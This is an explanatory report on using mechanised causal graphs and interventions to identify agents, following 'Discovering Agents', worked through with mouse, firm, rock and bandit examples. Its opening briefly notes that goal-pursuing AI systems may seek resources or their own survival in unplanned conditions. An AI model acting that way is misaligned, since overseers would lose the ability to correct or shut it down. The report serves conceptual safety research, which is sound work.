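# Using Mechanised Causal Graphs to Decide What Counts as an Agent

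## What the rule says and what it is meant to settle

In economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses its actions for their expected consequences. People and firms are standard examples of agents, rocks are a standard example of non-agents, and thermostats, game-playing programs and trained neural networks fall somewhere in between. AI safety researchers care about the in-between cases because a system that competently pursues a goal may keep pursuing it in conditions its designers never planned for, and may seek resources or its own survival along the way.

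A mechanised causal graph is one tool for deciding whether a system is an agent. It is a cause-and-effect diagram of the quantities in a system, such as a price, a position or a reward. It also shows the rules that fix how each quantity responds to its causes, and any influence those rules have on one another. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses these graphs to define an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, if its actions had different effects on the world. This report calls that definition the adaptation rule.

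The rule is meant to settle which variables count as decisions and which as goals, a choice that measures of goal-directedness usually leave to the modeller. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines one such measure. In its smallest example, a mouse sees a block of cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. The modeller picks the mouse's move as a candidate decision and getting the cheese as a candidate goal, then predicts how a mouse with that goal would behave at each level of competence. The score is the margin by which the best-fitting prediction beats a coin toss. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the maximum for a two-way choice.

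That calculation treats the mouse's move, rather than the cheese's position or anything else, as the possible decision. A modeller could test each variable in turn, but someone still has to choose the list of variables. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) rely on a similar choice in *Agents and Devices*, where they assume "a clearly identified system" with inputs and outputs for simplicity. Some writers argue that goal-directedness itself depends on the observer. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) compares observers to tailors who cut out an agent by setting the limits of the system, so the same physical material may or may not show goal-directed behaviour depending on where those limits are set. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measure only captures how well a formal model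 fits the system.

Kenton and colleagues are more hopeful. They object that modellers often assume a causal model of an agent without much justification, and that a wrong model can lead to a wrong safety analysis. They want modellers to determine the model by experiment instead.

### The firm and the rock

The informal argument for the rule rests on two examples. A firm sets the price of its product to maximise profit, and it would probably set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, so it is optimal for cutting the flow of water. If the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size and the water would run past it.

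If we look only at what happens, we find an optimum in both cases. The difference appears when someone changes how the price affects sales, or how the rock affects the flow. Kenton and colleagues describe this difference with a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saying that an agent's outputs are "moved by reasons", where the reason for an action is the outcome the agent expects from it.

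A firm that never learned of the change in its customers would keep its old price, and an observer could mistake it for a non-agent, like a rock. A negative result is therefore weak evidence unless the system had a fair chance to notice the change and respond. The system must also respond for the sake of the effects. If a wider pipe let through more water and the water wore the rock down, the rock's size would respond to the width of the pipe, but nobody would call the rock an agent. The formal version of the rule includes a check that excludes responses of this kind.

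The firm and the rock are thought experiments meant to make the definition plausible. Some later writers have built on it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), for example, bases its notion of functional agency on the rule. Functional agency concerns what a system does, regardless of whether it has experiences.

### Graphs, equations and labels

The exact rule uses causal graphs, which have a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. For the mouse, let S be the side the cheese is on, D the mouse's move and T whether the mouse gets the cheese. The arrows run from S to D, because the mouse sees the cheese before it moves, and from both S and D to T.

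A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes and a random term that stands for everything outside the model:

V = f(direct causes of V, noise)

T is 1 if D equals S and 0 otherwise, so its equation has no noise term. The graph has an arrow from one variable to another exactly when the second variable's equation depends on the first.

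An intervention replaces an equation. A hard intervention replaces it with a constant. If an experimenter picks the mouse up and sets it down on the left wherever the cheese is, D no longer depends on S. A soft intervention replaces the equation with a different function, which may still depend on the same causes. An experimenter could rig the cage so that the mouse gets cheese only when it moves away from the block it sees, and the equation for T would become "1 if D differs from S". Soft interventions like this one are the natural test for the adaptation rule because they change the effect of the mouse's move without directly changing the move. A mouse that learned how the rigged cage worked would begin to walk away from the block.

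A game graph is a causal graph in which each variable is labelled as a decision, a utility or a chance variable. Diagrams show these as squares, diamonds and circles, with a colour for each agent. Utility variables hold what an agent is trying to maximise, and chance variables are the rest. The model gives an equation for every variable except the decisions. For each decision, the agent supplies a decision rule, which is a function (possibly a random one) from the information available at that point to an action. The arrows into a decision show what that information is. An agent's decision rules together make up its policy. A lone agent picks the policy with the highest expected total utility. With several agents, the usual assumption is a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies.

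The game graph for the mouse keeps the arrows already drawn and adds only labels, which mark D as a decision, T as a utility and S as a chance variable. A modeller normally assigns these labels at the start, by intuition. Kenton and colleagues propose to derive them from interventions.

### Interventions before and after the policy

In a model that contains agents, the effect of an intervention depends on whether the agents know about it when they choose their policies. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes pre-policy interventions, which agents learn of before they choose a policy, from post-policy interventions, which come afterwards and leave the policies unchanged. In its job market example, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. Going to university lowers the worker's payoff by 1 if hard-working and 2 if lazy, and getting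 a job raises it by 5. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from turning a hard worker away. Its automated hiring system can observe the worker's education but not their temperament.

Suppose someone forces the worker to go to university and the hiring system gets no information about this intervention. The system keeps its existing policy. That policy rejects graduates in some equilibria and hires them in others, so the worker's expected payoff can be as low as −3/2 or as high as 7/2.

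If the firm instead knows about the compulsion before it sets its hiring policy, a degree no longer gives it any information about temperament. Hiring a graduate is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = ½ to the firm on average, and rejecting one is worth −½, so the firm hires every graduate and the worker's expected payoff is certain to be 5 − 3/2 = 7/2. Hammond and colleagues analyse a similar case, a publicly known lottery for university places, in which the firm again offers everyone a job and the worker's expected payoff is 17/4.

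The difference between "before" and "after" lies in the information the agents have when they decide, and Hammond and colleagues warn against reading the words as moments in time. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) generalises the idea to agents who each see only some of the interventions, so one player may know about an intervention that another does not.

The adaptation rule is a claim about pre-policy interventions. The firm that reprices has learned of the change in its customers and revised its policy. Post-policy interventions leave all policies unchanged by definition, so they would not distinguish the firm from the rock. In a mechanised causal graph, pre-policy interventions act on the rules (the mechanisms), while post-policy interventions act on the quantities.

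### How the rule differs from the intentional stance and from compression

Dennett's own account of agency is about explanation. One can predict a falling stone's motion from physics, which he calls the physical stance. One can also take the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will act on them. On his view, it is right to ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

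Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation. They describe a system's record of inputs and outputs in two ways, as the work of a device, which maps inputs to outputs directly, and as the work of an agent, which approximately optimises some goal. Each description assigns the record a probability, and Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, gives the probability that the system is an agent. They tested this on a marker moving around a small simulated grid containing coloured balloons. When the marker ran in circles for 25 steps, the negative log-probability of its path was 18.01 under the device description and 37.48 under the agent description, so the method classified it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the figures were 18.16 and 11.31, and the method classified it as an agent. A negative log-probability is also the length of the shortest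 code for the record under that description, so Kenton and colleagues class this as a compression definition, in which an agent is a system whose behaviour becomes short to describe once one knows its goal.

They find two faults in it. One concerns very simple systems, whose behaviour is already so short to describe that there is nothing left to compress. The formulas in *Agents and Devices* show this. Suppose a system has one kind of input and two possible actions, and takes the same action T times in a row. With a uniform prior over how error-prone the system is, that record has a probability of 1/(T + 1) whether the system is described as a device or as an agent for whom that action is best, so the odds stay even however large T is. The fault is narrow, though, because a second kind of input can break the tie. If the cheese is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, ten successful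 trials split evenly have a probability of 1/36 under the device description and 1/11 under the description of a cheese-seeker.

The more serious objection is that compression takes account only of what a system actually does, and so may mistake an accidental optimum for a pursued one. Kenton and colleagues give the rock in the pipe as their example. It is not the best one, because "stays where it is" is about as short a device description as there could be, and Orseau and colleagues themselves treat a falling stone as a clear case for physics. The objection has more force against a measure that scores a single goal without a rival device description. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy gets the top score whenever it is uniquely optimal for the chosen utility. If a modeller labels the rock's size a decision, with one right size among many, the rock gets full marks for blocking pipes.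 (They have a complaint of their own about the adaptation rule, which is that someone must label by hand which variables are mechanisms, and that the result is only a yes or a no.)

The compression and adaptation rules clearly disagree about complicated systems that no longer change. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which picks strong moves in a single pass without searching ahead. Described as a device, it is a huge list of weights, while described as an agent, it "wants to win at the game of go", so it strongly invites the intentional stance. The adaptation rule tests whether the network would choose moves differently if the same moves led to different results, and a network that has finished learning has no obvious means of changing. Whether that makes the compression verdict a mistake depends on what one wants the word "agent" for. The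 goal of winning is an excellent guide to the network's next move in an ordinary game, but a poor guide to what it would do if the rules of Go changed. Kenton and colleagues care about the second kind of question because they want to know which effects a system is trying to bring about.

"Discovering Agents" leaves open whether its rule is an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it. The two will often give the same verdict, since anyone who took the intentional stance towards the firm would also expect it to reprice, but they rely on different evidence. The intentional stance depends on which description of a system is more useful, and observers with different background knowledge may reasonably disagree about that. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their probability subjective. Under the rule, observers who use the same variables and carry out the same interventions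 should agree on whether the policy changes.

### Labels on variables, and no outline round an object

That agreement depends on the observers having the same variables, and it covers less than the one-sentence version of the rule suggests, because that version is about systems and the procedure only labels variables. For the firm, the procedure would, if all went well, mark the price as a decision and profit as a utility, and leave sales as a chance variable. No node stands for the firm itself, so anyone who wants a boundary between agent and environment has to infer it. The agent controls the decisions, observes whatever has an arrow into them and aims at the utilities, and the rest is environment. This boundary is defined by roles, so it doesn't determine whether the warehouse, or an outside consultant who recommends prices, is part of the firm. A modeller who added variables for either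 might get different labels. Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels have meaning only relative to the variables in the model.

Flint (2020) defined an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. "Discovering Agents" objects that this leaves open which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. The paper's own rule does better, since it at least singles out the variables through which an agent acts, but it still does not divide up a physical object.

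Published summaries of the work have become more careful on this point. The abstract of the 2022 preprint describes an algorithm "for discovering agents from empirical data", and DeepMind's public account from the same year, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), uses the same words. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence later reprinted the journal version's abstract as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). That abstract describes an algorithm for discovering "the presence of agents" and adds "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

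The added words make the abstract match what the preprint already contained. The preprint's central theorem, that the algorithms recover the correct game graph, holds under five stated assumptions and takes the variables as given. The preprint offers some practical advice on choosing the variables, but no algorithm for doing so.

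## Choosing variables and defining their mechanisms

Testing whether a policy changes requires first choosing the variables and defining the mechanism of each. Kenton and colleagues formalise this starting point as a mechanised structural causal model. Its object-level variables are the quantities being modelled, and its mechanism variables are the rules that govern them, with exactly one mechanism for each quantity.

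Their running example is another mouse, this time on ice. It stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The object-level variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism of the position is the iciness of the floor, and the mechanism of getting the cheese is the cheese's placement. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the cheese is on the right only one time in ten, that probability falls to 0.3, and a mouse that has learned of the change will choose left. An arrow from the mechanism of getting the cheese to the mechanism of the choice represents this response.

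The definition allows three kinds of arrow. Object-level arrows connect quantities, a functional arrow leads from each mechanism to its own quantity, and mechanism arrows connect mechanisms. If the data show an arrow from a quantity to a mechanism, the discovery algorithm stops with an error. Learning seems to consist of such arrows, since a mouse, for example, revises its decision rule after particular successes and failures. A modeller can avoid this problem by treating a whole series of trials as a single trial, as the example of a bandit algorithm will show.

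Mechanism arrows can form a loop, although object-level arrows cannot. For example, two rival firms may each have a pricing policy that depends on the other's. Equations that refer to each other in this way can have several solutions or none. If two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each will keep left if the other keeps left and right if the other keeps right, then both keeping left is a solution, and so is both keeping right. Kenton and colleagues assume that there is exactly one solution under every intervention, which excludes the drivers. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) drop that assumption in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Each solution then produces its own causal model of the quantities, so the whole model predicts a set of distributions instead of one.

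Mechanism variables predate 2022. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid described a graph in which every quantity has a "parameter" variable that fixes its distribution. Kenton and colleagues report that he acknowledged possible links between the parameter variables but did not pursue them, so in his graphs no arrow runs into one. Such a graph represents the firm and the rock in the same way, because it shows that each has a rule that fixes its output but not whether that rule would change with the world.

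Much of causal machine learning assumes that mechanisms are independent, meaning that changing one leaves the others unchanged. The usual example is that the distribution of altitudes differs between countries, but the physical law relating air temperature to altitude does not. Kenton and colleagues accept this assumption for physical systems but argue that it fails for an agent's decision rule. This follows almost directly from their definition of an agent as a system whose policy responds to other mechanisms, since a model whose mechanisms are all independent cannot contain such a system.

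### Advice on variables

Kenton and colleagues advise that a variable should represent something the modeller cares about, either because an agent might use it to exert influence or because it is valuable in itself. It should be fully clear how to measure and set both the variable and its mechanism. The variable's possible values should be exhaustive and mutually exclusive, so "left" and "right" are not enough for a mouse that sometimes sits still. Variables should also be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another.

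A modeller also has to classify each variable correctly as an ordinary variable or a mechanism. An earlier paper by Langlois and Everitt modelled a program whose decisions a human can override, and drew the program's policy as an ordinary variable with an arrow into it from the override. A reader could take that arrow to mean that the program receives information about each override before it decides. The redrawn graph treats the policy as a mechanism, with an arrow into it from the rule that governs overriding. This shows that the program has adapted to how overriding works in general, but has no information about the particular override when it decides.

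Giving utilities their own nodes can violate the requirement that variables be logically independent. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of two agents, one who wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and one who wants as few as possible. If each agent's utility has its own node, one node always equals the negative of the other. Because this connection is logical rather than causal, no intervention could set the first to 10 and the second to 3. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a utility as a function of the quantities in the graph and don't give it a node.

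This objection seems right for preferences but weaker for artificial reward signals. Two programs that receive +1 and −1 per bicycle store those rewards as separate numbers, and an engineer could alter one without touching the other. The remedy also makes the graph less informative. A single node for the number of bicycles shows that both agents respond to it, but not which agent wants more and which wants fewer, even though the adaptation rule was supposed to let us read goals off the graph.

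### Which actions count as setting a variable

A modeller must know how to set each variable, which is harder than it sounds. Total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL, is a standard example. In the stylised version in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025), a unit of LDL raises a heart-disease score by 2 and a unit of HDL lowers it by 1. In passively collected data, one extra unit of total cholesterol goes with a score half a unit higher. But an experimenter who raises total cholesterol by one unit will see the score rise by 2 if the unit is LDL and fall by 1 if it is HDL. Adding total cholesterol to a graph that already contains LDL and HDL doesn't solve the problem, because a sum is not logically independent of its parts.

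The same paper shows how easily this kind of ambiguity can protect a false model. In an invented dialogue, Sofia believes that A causes B. She tells Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its old distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A's distribution changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries again until A's distribution doesn't change, and she concludes that she was right. Sofia accepts an action as the intervention only when the result agrees with her model, so no result could count against it. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald prove that if actions are matched to interventions this way, every causal model that fits the passive data is also correct about interventions.

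They go on to prove that four reasonable-looking conditions lead straight back to Sofia's position:

- If an action has the same results as an intervention in the model, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller has listed.
- An action that creates dependencies the graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

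So a modeller has to give something up. One option is to count only the simplest action that brings about the change. That would disqualify a study of smoking in which the participants take up exercise to protect their hearts. But simplicity can be measured in different ways, and the choice of measure can decide whether the model is right. Suppose someone picks one of six positions, with 1, 2 and 3 on the left. Odd-numbered positions give +1 and even-numbered ones give −1. A model in which going left gives +1 two times in three is correct if the simplest way to go left is to choose evenly among the three left-hand positions. It is wrong if the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, because the nearest left-hand position is 2, which gives −1.

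These theorems don't involve agents, but anyone who applies the adaptation rule could fall into Sofia's habit. Mechanism interventions are pre-policy, meaning they happen before the policy is chosen, so the system must have a chance to learn of them. If the policy stays the same, a modeller who is sure the system is an agent can say it never had a proper chance to learn of the intervention. If the policy changes, a sceptic can say the experimenter disturbed the policy directly. To prevent both responses, someone has to specify in advance, without looking at the policy, what counts as a fair chance to learn and what counts as changing one mechanism alone.

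There is little established practice to guide these choices for trained AI systems. Jørgensen and colleagues mention attempts to make a language model more honest. Developers might use people's ratings of its answers as a training signal, or train it against a written set of principles, and people have no shared intuition about whether these are two ways of making the same intervention. A test of whether a model's policy depends on some feature of its training would raise the same question.

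### A bandit in two rounds

One way to specify the intervention in advance is to have the system face the same situation many times. The experimenter makes a change in every round, waits until learning has converged, and then examines the policy. Kenton and colleagues propose this method and measure a mechanism by observing many rounds after convergence, though they concede that, strictly, it would take infinitely many. An object-level intervention is then a change in a single later round, which comes too late for the policy to adapt.

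Their appendix derives a mechanised graph from a repeated situation. The example is a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms and collects a reward. Each round has two quantities, the arm and the reward. The arm's mechanism is the policy that picks it, and the reward's mechanism is the payoff rule that determines it.

1. Draw two rounds with quantities only. In each round an arrow runs from the arm to the reward.
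2. Add the mechanisms. The policy in round two depends on which arm the program picked in round one and what it paid, so arrows run from both of those quantities to the second policy.
3. Marginalise the first round's arm and reward, which means removing them from the graph while keeping the influence that passed through them. The path from the first payoff rule through the first reward to the second policy becomes a direct arrow.
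4. Merge the two policies into one variable, and the two payoff rules into another. To observe the merged policy is to observe the second one, while to set it is to set both.

The remaining graph has one arm, one reward, one policy and one payoff rule, with an arrow from the payoff rule to the policy. Removing the first round's quantities also removed the arrows from quantities to mechanisms, which the definition forbids. An arrow from the first policy to the second would have become a loop from the merged policy to itself, which the formalism does not permit.

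To illustrate what the arrow means, suppose arm A pays out 70% of the time and arm B 30%. The program picks its first arm at random, stays with it if it pays and switches if it doesn't. Its second-round policy is then to pick A with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7. If the experimenter swaps the payoff rates in both rounds, this probability falls to 0.3. If the experimenter swaps them only in round two, the probability stays at 0.7, because the program could not have detected the change before choosing.

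In the last case, the second policy responds to the first payoff rule and never to the second, which comes after it. The merged graph has an arrow from "the payoff rule" to "the policy" only because the experimenter always changes both rules together. In this derivation, acting for the sake of an action's effects means acting on what similar actions led to before. That is a sensible account of a learner as long as the rounds are alike.

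Dividing the interaction into rounds also helps to tell a mechanism from an ordinary observation. Information that arrives within a round belongs to the quantities, as when the mouse in the earlier example sees where the cheese is and then moves. Information carried over from earlier rounds shapes the policy. But the modeller has to choose what counts as a round, and sometimes more than one choice is reasonable. A commuter who sees a "road closed" sign and turns off may have changed her policy, or she may be following an old policy of taking the usual road unless it is closed. If a round is one journey, the sign is an observation and her policy is the same as yesterday. If a round is one junction, the sign belongs to an earlier round, and her policy at the turning has changed.

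### Systems that have no obvious rounds

Ryan Carey, a co-author of earlier work with Tom Everitt on causal models of incentives, doubted that anyone could divide variables into quantities and mechanisms for physical systems in general. Commenting on a forum post by Kenton and colleagues, he agreed that the rule works well once the variables are neatly divided, but asked where that division is supposed to come from. Making it requires knowing what counts as a policy (whether a spinal reflex does, for example) and which causes of the policy represent the action's influence on the world. An action can't cause the policy that produced it, so the policy must respond to something that represents the action's effects.

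Carey gave the example of an ant that decides to fight. He asked whether the decision comes from a representation of a desire to save the queen and, if so, how accurate the ant's belief about the coming battle must be to qualify. He suspected that such questions have no objectively right answers. In his view, the clear definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that the bandit appendix deserved more prominence because it yields a natural division for anyone who knows the object-level variables of a repeated game. He said the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat's behaviour reflects its designers' decisions. He gave the same answer about the ant.

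This is a good reply for systems that learn. The earlier rounds are the stand-in that Carey asked about, and the accuracy of the system's beliefs no longer matters, only whether its policy changes when the payoff rule does. A person, a laboratory mouse and a bandit algorithm all go through something like rounds. So does a program during reinforcement learning, where it plays many episodes and receives a reward for each.

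The answer about the reflex is much weaker. The rounds would have to be generations, and setting a mechanism would mean changing what the reflex leads to for long enough that natural selection could respond. Biologists can do something of the kind with bacteria, but nobody can do it with humans, and it isn't even clear what to imagine. If pulling a hand away from a fire did no good, fire or skin would have to be very different, along with many other things. Jørgensen and colleagues quote the philosopher David Lewis on a similar puzzle, which asks what would have made the tail marks in the sand if kangaroos had no tails but everything else were as it is. Everitt's answer shows that the vocabulary of the rule extends to reflexes, but not that there is a definite experiment behind it.

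If nobody can set a mechanism, and it can be observed only through the quantity it governs, many different mechanisms will fit the same data, and the one in the graph is the modeller's invention. Kenton and colleagues more or less concede this when they advise having a clear way to measure and set every mechanism as well as every quantity. Taken strictly, their advice rules out some of the cases people most want to analyse. For example, a researcher can watch what someone chooses and ask what they want, but there is no agreed procedure for setting a person's lasting preferences to a chosen value.

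Instead of setting a mechanism or inventing one, a modeller could use variation that already exists. For example, firms in different towns face customers who differ in how sensitive they are to price, and the modeller could compare the firms' policies. But this is ordinary observational inference, with its usual risk that the towns differ in other ways, and the paper leaves it to future work.

In the same discussion under the post by Kenton and colleagues, Everitt also defended the work more generally, arguing that its main value is conceptual. He said that causality underlies notions such as incentive, influence and agency, and that whether practical algorithms for inferring causal graphs exist is "almost irrelevant". The override example supports him, since redrawing that diagram clarified what information the program has and when, without anyone running an experiment. This defence excuses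 the procedure for being resource-intensive or slow, but it helps less with the reflex, because an imagined experiment can only clarify a concept if we can say what running it would involve.

### How many mechanisms there are

Even when every mechanism is clear, there may be far too many settings to try. One of the five assumptions behind the paper's central theorem is that an experimenter can give a variable any deterministic mechanism, meaning any function from the values of its direct causes to its own value. For the mouse on ice, there are only four such functions for its position, because the position has two possible values and one cause, the mouse's choice, which also has two. The functions are always left, always right, the side the mouse chose, and the opposite side.

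Each further binary cause squares the number of possible functions, giving 16 for two causes and 256 for three. A variable with ten binary causes has 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of inputs. A function can assign either output to each combination, so there are 2^1024 functions, or about 1.8 × 10^308, and an experimenter can try only a tiny sample of them.

Replying to a question under the post by Kenton and colleagues, Zachary Kenton estimated, without having looked at it in detail, that the algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of variables. This is about right for the number of pairs of variables to test. Ten causes and one effect, together with their mechanisms, make 22 variables and 462 possible arrows. But for each possible arrow, the algorithm as written runs through every setting of all the other variables, including the functions just counted.

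The theorem's proof uses only a few chosen mechanisms, so an experimenter can find an agent without trying every possible one. The experimenter first sets the utility equal to the decision, so that the agent gets 1 for one action and 0 for the other, and then swaps the rewards. If the policy flips, that pair of settings is enough to establish the arrow. The hard part is creating the settings. An experimenter can write any function the test needs into a software simulation, but cannot, for example, make customers in a real market buy only when the price is an odd number of pence.

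An arrow is absent only if the policy stays the same under every setting. A firm might ignore small shifts in demand, since reprinting its catalogue costs more than it would gain, but reprice at once if demand collapsed. An experimenter who tried only small shifts would classify the price as an ordinary quantity and fail to identify the firm as an agent.

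## Running the interventions and reading off decisions and goals

The mouse on ice is small enough to take through the whole procedure by hand. Write D for its choice, X for the side it ends up on and U for whether it gets the cheese. Let p be the probability that it ends up on the side it chose (originally 0.75), and q the probability that the cheese is on the right (originally 0.9). Its chance of getting the cheese is:

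- pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) if it chooses right
- (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) if it chooses left

With the original values, choosing right gives 0.70 and choosing left gives 0.30. Moving the cheese so that q = 0.1 swaps these values. Suppose the experimenter instead puts the cheese back and makes the floor so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, with p = 0.25. Choosing right then gives 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30 and choosing left gives 0.70, so left is again the best choice. With both changes at once, the best choice is right.

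The advantage of choosing right over choosing left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and the best choice depends only on its sign. Lowering p from 0.75 to 0.55 shrinks the advantage from 0.40 to 0.08 but leaves it positive, so even a perfectly informed mouse would keep going right. If q is exactly 0.5, the advantage is zero for every p, so changing the floor gives the mouse no reason to change its choice. An experimenter who tried only these settings would wrongly conclude that the mouse ignores the floor.

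### Finding the arrows

The procedure works on six variables. Three are the quantities D, X and U. The other three are their mechanisms: the mouse's decision rule, the floor rule (how X depends on D) and the cheese rule (how U depends on X). To find the arrows among them, Kenton and colleagues use a method they call leave-one-out causal discovery:

1. Begin with no arrows.
2. Pick an ordered pair of variables, a possible cause and a possible effect.
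3. Fix every other variable at some value.
4. Set the possible cause to one value and then to another, and compare the distribution of the possible effect in the two cases.
5. If the distributions differ, draw the arrow and move on to the next pair.
6. If they are the same, try other values, both for the possible cause and for the variables held fixed. Leave the arrow out only if no combination makes a difference.

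Given exact distributions, this method always recovers the right graph, because a causal graph has an arrow exactly where one variable's equation depends on another, and the method checks for that dependence directly.

Fixing everything else separates direct influence from indirect influence. The mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese, but only through its position. Once the experimenter fixes the position, changing the choice doesn't change whether the mouse gets the cheese, so there is no arrow from D to U. The method also deals with mechanisms that share a cause. If the laboratory staff move the cheese on cold nights, when the floor is also icier, the floor rule and the cheese rule will vary together in passively collected data, but not in the experiment, because the experimenter sets one and watches the other.

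The mouse's six variables make 30 ordered pairs, and seven of them get arrows. Two arrows connect the quantities (D to X, and X to U), three lead from a mechanism to its own quantity, and two lead to the decision rule, one from the floor rule and one from the cheese rule. The calculations above support those last two, since the policy flips when p changes from 0.75 to 0.25 with q held at 0.9, and when q changes from 0.9 to 0.1 with p held at 0.75.

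While testing these two arrows, the experimenter also fixes the quantities themselves, for example by forcing the mouse to go left. The experimenter can still see how the policy responds because, on the repeated-trials reading, the forcing happens in a single late round, after the policy has settled. The policy therefore reflects the floor and the cheese in the earlier rounds.

Roman Leventov, in a response to the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, objected that this is a dangerous simplification for agents that can reflect on and plan their own policies. People sometimes change a policy because of a single event. If fixing a quantity in one round changed the policy, the method would draw an arrow from a quantity to a mechanism, and the next step would stop with an error. The modeller would then at least notice the failure, and would have to choose shorter rounds or different variables.

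### Telling a goal from a means to it

The mouse's decision rule responds to both the floor and the cheese, but the mouse presumably cares about the cheese for its own sake and about its position only as a way to get cheese. Algorithm 1 in the paper runs leave-one-out discovery, then applies two further tests to each arrow between mechanisms and labels those that pass both as terminal edges.

Both tests cut a variable off from its causes among the quantities by giving it a new mechanism that doesn't depend on them. This is called a structural mechanism intervention. A floor that always throws the mouse left cuts X off from D, and so does a floor that throws it left or right at random. Because these interventions change mechanisms, the mouse has a chance to learn about them.

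Take an arrow from some variable's mechanism to the decision rule. The tests, which I will name here for convenience, are:

- **The value test:** does the decision rule still respond when the variable's own children are cut off from it? If so, the agent cares about the variable itself and not just about what it leads to.
- **The purpose test:** does the decision rule stop responding when the decision's children are cut off from the decision? If so, the earlier response was for the sake of something the decision could affect.

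If the rules are deterministic, there are four possible floor rules and four possible cheese rules, so the mouse's best choices fit in a small table. When both choices are equally good, we assume the mouse goes left out of habit.

| | Mouse ends up where it chose | Mouse ends up on the opposite side | Mouse always ends up left | Mouse always ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese on the right | right | left | left (tie) | left (tie) |
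| Cheese on the left | left | right | left (tie) | left (tie) |
| Cheese on both sides | left (tie) | left (tie) | left (tie) | left (tie) |
| No cheese | left (tie) | left (tie) | left (tie) | left (tie) |

We test the arrow from the cheese rule first. In the left-hand column, moving the cheese from right to left changes the choice from right to left. Getting the cheese has no children in the model, so the value test cuts nothing and the response remains. For the purpose test, we cut X off from D, which leaves only the two columns in which the floor determines where the mouse ends up. The choice is left in every cell of those columns, so the cheese rule no longer makes a difference. The arrow passes both tests and is terminal.

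The arrow from the floor rule fails the value test, so it is an ordinary arrow. In the top row, a floor that reverses the mouse's choice changes the best choice from right to left. But when we cut U off from X, only the two bottom rows are left, in which the mouse gets cheese everywhere or nowhere, and the best choice in those rows doesn't change with the floor rule. Position matters to this mouse only as a way to get cheese.

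The terminal edge goes from the cheese rule to the decision rule, even though the mouse chooses before it finds out about the cheese. Kenton and colleagues point out that this fits Scott Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past, through the agent's model of the future.

A terminal edge identifies which variable an agent cares about, but not whether the agent wants more or less of it. A mouse that hates cheese would choose left with the original settings and right after q fell to 0.1. Its decision rule responds to the floor and the cheese, as the hungry mouse's does, so both tests give the same results for the two mice. Kenton and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that agents maximise their utility variables, so a model of the cheese-hating mouse would be missing its real utility, which is avoiding cheese. A modeller who doesn't know whether the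 mouse wants or avoids cheese has to look at its policy as well as the graph to find out.

### Why the purpose test is needed

Leave-one-out discovery already deals with mechanisms that vary together because of a shared cause. The purpose test is for cases where one mechanism influences another directly without anything acting for a purpose.

One of them is the rock that wears down faster in a wider pipe. The pipe's width is the mechanism for the flow, because it fixes how the flow depends on the rock's size. The mechanism for the rock's size responds to the pipe's width, so there is an arrow from the flow's mechanism to the size's mechanism. Flow has no children in this model, so that arrow passes the value test.

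To apply the purpose test, an experimenter has to stop the rock's size from affecting the flow, for instance by installing a pump that keeps the flow at a set rate whatever the rock's size. (When the variable under test is a direct effect of the supposed decision, as flow is here, the definition seems to make sense only if the experimenter compares rules that both ignore the decision, such as a slow pump and a fast one.) The fast pump still wears the rock down more than the slow one, even though the rock's size no longer affects the flow, so the rock's response to the flow can't have been for the sake of that effect. Algorithm 1 therefore removes the terminal label, and the rock does not count as an agent.

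This test is easy to get backwards. The paper informally describes it as checking whether the mechanism still responds after the cut, but does not add that a continued response counts against the variable being a decision. Leventov found this description confusing and suggested asking whether the mechanism stops responding, which is what the formal definition requires.

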